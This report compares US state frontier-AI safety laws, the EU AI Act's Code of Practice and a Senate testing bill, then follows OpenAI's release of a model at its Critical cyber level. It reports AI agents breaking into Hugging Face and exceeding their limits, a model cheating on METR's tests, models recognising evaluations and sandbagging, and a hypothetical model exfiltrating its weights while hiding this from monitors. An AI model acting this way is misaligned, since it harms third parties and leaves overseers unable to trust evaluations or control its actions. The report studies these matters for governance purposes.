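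California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or not following the company's own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Detecting violations is also a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

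### The definition, element by element

All three state laws now share one definition of catastrophic risk, and each phrase in it narrows what a developer has to consider. In CounselStack's copy of the California statute, the definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", but the statute's definitions explain neither adjective. In negligence cases, courts usually treat harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. "Material" suggests a risk large enough to affect a decision, but the definition gives no probability, so a developer facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster could not tell from the text whether that chance is material.

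The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it is deployed. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the only or main cause. This matters for biological attacks, in which a person would probably release the pathogen.

The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, which might include data. A week of lost business across a region could cost far more than $1 billion without damaging property in the ordinary sense. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year, but the newer definition has no such adjustment.

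All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". SB 1047 did not contain that phrase and expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks". The newer definition gives no test for telling one incident from several.

The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition omits SB 1047's final category, for other grave harms of comparable severity, and its coverage of precise instructions for a cyberattack. If a criminal closely directs a model while it breaks into a hospital's computers, the attack may fall outside the definition regardless of how many patients die, because it has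 human oversight.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form in "a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion is narrower than SB 1047's, under which a developer could have pointed to the same information in a model too small for the bill to cover. The second is risk from the federal government's lawful activity, which includes most military uses. The third is harm involving a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

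### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident." A developer has 15 days after discovering one to report it, or 24 hours if death is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| Critical safety incident | Must someone die or suffer injury? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them | Yes, death or bodily injury must result |
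| Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Not necessarily, since property damage above $1 billion would do |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, it must cause death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but it must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

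If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would probably have nothing to report under this list. The theft itself would hurt nobody, and later injuries might be hard to trace to it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The report would have been required even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

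An injury requirement usually lets a developer know whether an incident is covered. AI agents often do things that nobody requested, most of them trivial, and without the requirement a developer would have had to judge each one against a vague test of increased risk. But for loss of control and theft, SB 53 therefore excludes accidents with no victims, which are the easiest kind to learn from.

### The deployment ban that New York deleted

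In June 2025, while SB 53 was still in progress, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its employees.

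Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. If someone else inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Courts use similar tests in ordinary injury cases, so judges would have had a familiar starting point. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

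Governor Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and then negotiated a compromise with the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. New York enacts such compromises through a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second one to change it. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

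That bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the entire original article from 1 January 2027. The new article drops the ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four critical safety incidents, and "deploy" now covers only making a model available to others. The legislature's introductory findings still mention developers "taking due care", but no operative section requires it. Maximum penalties fall to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

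California and New York require almost identical frameworks, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as fully identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which makes an evasive framework somewhat easier to challenge. New York also has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours from when a developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury still have a 24-hour deadline.

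New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations and charges developers for its costs. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying its share of those costs. New York therefore still has a prohibition, but it depends on whether the developer has filed and paid, not on how dangerous the model is. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

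### Outside audits in Illinois

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its list of incidents, and sets reporting deadlines of 72 and 24 hours. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes one later has 90 days before this duty begins.

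The auditor needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may forbid copying. The final report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

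Akerman argues that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. The audit provides one, but it does not test whether the framework is any good. In the example above, an auditor would pass the company that tolerated a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and report a problem at the safer company. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked compliance with a duty of reasonable care, so they could have asked whether the precautions were adequate.

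According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The table compares the five texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act from 2027 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
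| Single incident required | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty (first; later) | 10%; 30% of training compute cost | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million |

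### Three invented cases

If a group made a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model and released it in a railway station, killing 60 people, the attack would clearly fit the shared definition, provided that the group could not have found the same instructions elsewhere. Under New York's original bill, 60 deaths would not have been enough unless at least 40 other people were seriously injured. An attack with a truck bomb designed using the model would fall outside the shared definition no matter how many people it killed, because conventional bombs are not on the list of weapons.

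Even in the nerve agent case, the deaths would not put the developer in breach of SB 53. The developer would have to report the incident, and it would face a penalty only if it failed to report it, had made false statements about the risk or had not followed its own framework. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary injury law.

If a group used a model's help to make a toxin and poisoned food at 20 restaurants over three months, killing ten people at each, the total would be 200 deaths, but no single attack would have killed more than 50 people. A prosecutor would argue that the attacks were one incident because they shared one plan, one group and one batch of toxin. The model's developer would answer that each attack had its own place, date and victims. A similar dispute arose in insurance after September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers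 litigated whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Juries gave different answers for different policies.

The developer's framework should cover this risk either way, because a model that can help poison one restaurant could foreseeably help poison a banquet. The reporting duty is less certain. If each attack is a separate incident, no catastrophic risk has materialised, and nothing else on the list clearly applies, so the developer might not have to report any of the 200 deaths. New York's original bill would have avoided this argument because it counted everyone the weapon killed or seriously injured.

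Suppose that during a test of its hacking skills, a model sends its own weights to rented servers in another country and continues to run there, but nobody is hurt. The items on exfiltration and loss of control would not apply, because both require death or bodily injury. If the model hid the transfer from its developer's monitoring, the item on deception might apply, but only if the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model left through a connection that an engineer had forgotten to close, and deceived nobody, the developer would have nothing to report. SB 1047 and New York's original bill both listed the escape of a model's weights, so either would have required a report within 72 hours if the escape showed an increased risk of critical harm.

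### Enforcement in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, then called for the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This amendment would extend the law to events in which nobody is injured.

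California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), also mentions broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California laws. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. Its account of the suit does not mention SB 53.

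California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

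Public nuisance is a much older and vaguer standard than anything in SB 53. To use it, Bonta must persuade a judge that careless testing of an AI model endangers the public, which is close to the question of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have put to the courts. He does not have to show that more than 50 people were hurt or that OpenAI departed from its own framework, and the profits he is seeking could far exceed $1 million. Newsom has also returned to one of the ideas he vetoed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in 2026 he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

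## Model evaluations as a legal duty under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers to test their models, whereas California, New York and Illinois mostly require them to publish a safety plan and follow it. Article 55 applies to any provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a class that Article 51 identifies mostly by training compute. The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (RGPD, *Article 55*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the Union.

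Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition has no numerical threshold like the American figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A slow social change would fit it more easily than it would fit the American wording, "a single incident". But a developer with only Article 55 as a guide would not know which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

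### What binds and what is optional

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the missing detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission, which published the chapter in July 2025.

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but signing the Code is optional. Under *Article 55*, a provider that neither signs nor follows a European technical standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either, according to the Code itself. The main benefit of signing is knowing in advance what the Commission expects to see. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار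 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models itself, restricting access to them and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

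### From naming a risk to releasing a model

A signatory begins by writing a framework that describes how it will assess and control systemic risk. It must then complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market. The assessment always covers four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more destructive;
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
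- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Under this wording, a loss of control can happen without hurting anyone. The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and a model building other AI models by itself. The Code doesn't define "reliably", so a provider whose model shuts down on command in 99 tests out of 100 has to decide whether that counts as reliable.

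The reporting rules also cover accidents without victims, which California's list mostly leaves out. Under the Code, "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a provider should file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The provider must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. The examples it must draw on include concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes, and the characteristics it considers include whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The shared American definition of catastrophic risk does not cover these. But the Code is less demanding for these additional risks, because a provider can use other criteria where measurable levels don't suit the risk.

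For each identified risk, the provider gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how harm might occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The Code is stricter about the tests. Testers need adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, using techniques at least as good as those of the people who might misuse it.

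Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the provider has searched early and found nobody suitable. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an earlier survey of experts, found that between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that independent audits before release would reduce risk, depending on the risk in question, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible.

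The provider then compares the results with its "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger that it defines for itself. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, to refer to the model's capabilities and to include at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a provider might define its second tier for cyberattacks as breaking into a simulated company network in at least one attempt in ten. The Code also requires a safety margin, in case the tests have underestimated the model or someone gets round its safeguards, so the provider might treat one success in twenty as reaching the tier. Another provider could choose one in three, if it could justify that choice.

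A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this process continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

Finally, the provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report justifies the decision to proceed and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. The report is normally due by the day of release, but the Office can let a provider acting in good faith send an interim version and take up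 to 15 business days to complete the rest. The Code does not require the Office's approval before release.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, another set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, but Arab 48 links that number to the safety questions.

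It is also somewhat unclear whether the requests were legally binding. Mondaq says they were. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For models, Article 91 lets the Commission require documents that show compliance with Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation under Article 92.

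The Commission toughened its language in September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside the limits set for them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Publicly raising a recall in connection with specific incidents is new for the Commission, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it need not rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information. Such a request does not in itself establish that a company has broken the law.

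### One model and three time horizons

If the Commission takes a company to court over a dangerous model, test results will probably be central to the case. A June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives an idea of how well such results might withstand scrutiny.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not a measure of how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

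GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested on the same setup. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical law that bans releasing any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Release under a 24-hour limit |
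|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Allowed |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Forbidden |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Forbidden |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, since the model has not done the work. That may underestimate a model that took a shortcut but could have done the work. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model, because finding a hidden answer does not require the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. For a law about cyberattacks, the ability to exploit a flaw in the test might itself be a concern.

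A statute could settle this by naming METR's usual method. The model would then appear to pass, but the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour limit. A regulator could not show with 95 per cent confidence that the model was over the limit, nor could a developer show with the same confidence that it was under. The same is true of the 71-hour estimate. The outcome would therefore depend on which side had the burden of proof, which a limit of "24 hours" does not specify.

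METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It nevertheless concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. A statute that relied only on the measured figure would not take this expert judgment into account.

A court would also ask how independent the testers were. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. The Code gives somewhat better protection to outside evaluators who study a model after its release, because the provider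 normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Two scores on the same puzzles

Besides cheating, the test setup can also change a model's results. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on it with one test setup and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

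A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long conversations. The choice of harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the harness with OpenAI's features, 34 points above its best score on the standard one.

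If a law restricted any model scoring above 80 per cent, Astra would be restricted when tested with its developer's tools but not under the standard setup. ARC Prize defends both setups because the standard one compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its own developer provides. A regulator worried about danger should usually want the second, since a criminal would use whatever worked best. The Code follows this approach by requiring tests to match both the model's expected use and the abilities of those who might misuse it.

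The two scores are also easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had also published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those scores came from different setups. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, and ARC Prize says a near-perfect score doesn't prove human-level general intelligence. But a legal limit on a benchmark of dangerous capabilities would have the same problem unless the law specified the setup as well as the score, and the setup would soon become outdated.

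### Why it is harder to show that a model cannot do something

One genuine success at a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not prompt it in the right way. A law that forbids release above some level of capability relies on the model's failures at such tasks whenever a developer claims that its model is safe.

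Even a perfectly designed test leaves some doubt. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is *(1 − p)^n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible, which is approximately

*p ≈ 3 / n*

If testers make 100 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, a group that made 200 attempts would expect six successes. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. That is practical for short questions that a computer can mark, but hardly for a laboratory exercise with human volunteers.

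The formula assumes that the test resembles real use, and often nobody knows whether it does. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 and enabled two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that compressed long conversations. The score tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. More attempts with the original settings would probably have produced more failures and false certainty.

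OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the missing ability, because a high score on a reasoning benchmark helps sell a model. If a high score had prevented the model's release, the company would have had a strong reason to leave the settings alone. The Code tries to counter this incentive by requiring state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's abilities, but to prove that a provider had neglected a better method, an official would have to know about that method.

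### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. It might then do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual in a test of its conduct.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a single training run. This doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour each time it recognised a test, but testers can't assume that a more capable model will be as easy to test as a less capable one. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the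 test environment, though it gave no percentage.

METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because settling it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. If the law treated a clean result as permission to release, a model that had learned to avoid detection would pass.

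The Code covers part of this. Its definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and providers must minimise that risk during testing and allow for uncertainty in their safety margins. Outside evaluators can also get access to a model's written reasoning. The Code sets no limit on how often a model may recognise a test before the result stops counting, and any particular figure would be hard to justify today.

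### A bill for compulsory government testing

A U.S. bill would take the testing away from the companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

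The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The tests would be standardised and classified, and expert teams would attack the model as a sophisticated enemy might.

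But the bill does not require a model to pass its evaluation, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the department reported that it would help terrorists build a weapon. The results would mainly inform Congress, and the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to it within 360 days, including possible licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory oversight of developers, but argues that the duty to provide information and the penalties would make it a regulatory scheme in practice. It also notes that the bill contains no new funding.

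S. 2938 sets no pass mark, so its broad definitions are less of a problem than they seem. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 would qualify. If this definition triggered a ban, the ban would cover every existing model. In the bill, it only determines what data officials collect, and they can ignore trivial cases. The list of adverse incidents also includes a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", although it is hard to see how a laboratory test of one model could measure that.

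Under the European system, the provider chooses and runs most of the tests, a weakness that government testing avoids. But a negative result from a government test is no more conclusive, and federal testers would also face models that can recognise when they are being tested. The testers might also know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from a model, though access to its weights and code would help.

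### Legislating the process and leaving out the score

Neither Article 55 nor S. 2938 sets a score that a model must not exceed, and the 2026 measurements suggest that this was sensible. If a statute with a 24-hour limit had passed in June, the first three-way disagreement over measurements would have arisen that same month. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, so a benchmark that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones one year may no longer do so the next. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods changes as the methods improve, without a new law. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the Code for turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that would probably make companies' practices safer.

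The obvious objection is that developers assess their own models. They choose the risk tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, all while competing to release their models first. In Kaplow's terms, the Code is a standard, and the regulated company decides what it requires before any official does. Similarly, companies set the capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

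The Code makes lenient grading harder. Before it decides on release, a provider must define its tiers and the safeguards each would require. It must also explain its choices to the AI Office, and officials can compare one company's tiers with another's. If a company set its limit at a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, as SB 53 would allow, the Commission could reply that this risk is unacceptable and demand changes or restrict the model. But the Commission would have no numerical limit to cite. It would have to rely on words such as "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and a company's lawyers could dispute those words for a long time.

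A legislature could leave the choice of tests to experts and still decide how much risk the public should bear. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk requires people to decide how much they will accept. Under the Code, the provider's managers make that decision, at least at first. A law might instead set a maximum probability of mass deaths and require each provider to show that its model stays below it. This limit would still apply when benchmarks became outdated. But proving compliance would be extremely difficult, because nobody can yet turn a test score into a reliable probability of catastrophe. The limit might lead to falsely precise estimates, or to a ban on any model whose risk nobody could estimate.

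For now, the objection about self-grading depends largely on whether the AI Office can challenge what companies send it. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and offer higher pay to attract technical experts, in a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply. If the compute threshold stays at 10^25 while more companies cross it, the same officials will have more reports to read and less time to question the tiers in each one. The FRONTIER Act would instead give much of the checking to licensed private verifiers.

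## What happened when GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice choose their own risk tiers, so much depends on what they do when a model reaches one. OpenAI had set similar levels in its own safety policy. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the policy's highest level, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, although the policy's instruction for a model at that level is to "halt further development".

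### What the policy required

OpenAI published the first version of the policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. Astra's assessment used the definitions in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two levels in each area, High and Critical. The policy is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which are much larger harms than those in the state laws.

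A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

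OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and it must also have them during development if the model is at the Critical level. The 2025 document sets a standard for safeguards at the High level but not at the Critical one. It therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

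OpenAI makes all of these decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

### From suspicion to release

After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued work that met them.

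OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses the pause together with the finding on Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. In mid-August the largest planned training run and many workloads involving Astra were still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that staff could not proceed with those workloads until they met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

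On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

The version that OpenAI released on 3 September refuses most advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave the stronger cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them to vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, states that with the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. The public model therefore still has the dangerous ability, and OpenAI has to keep the safeguards working to restrict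 it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

### How OpenAI decided that the model was Critical

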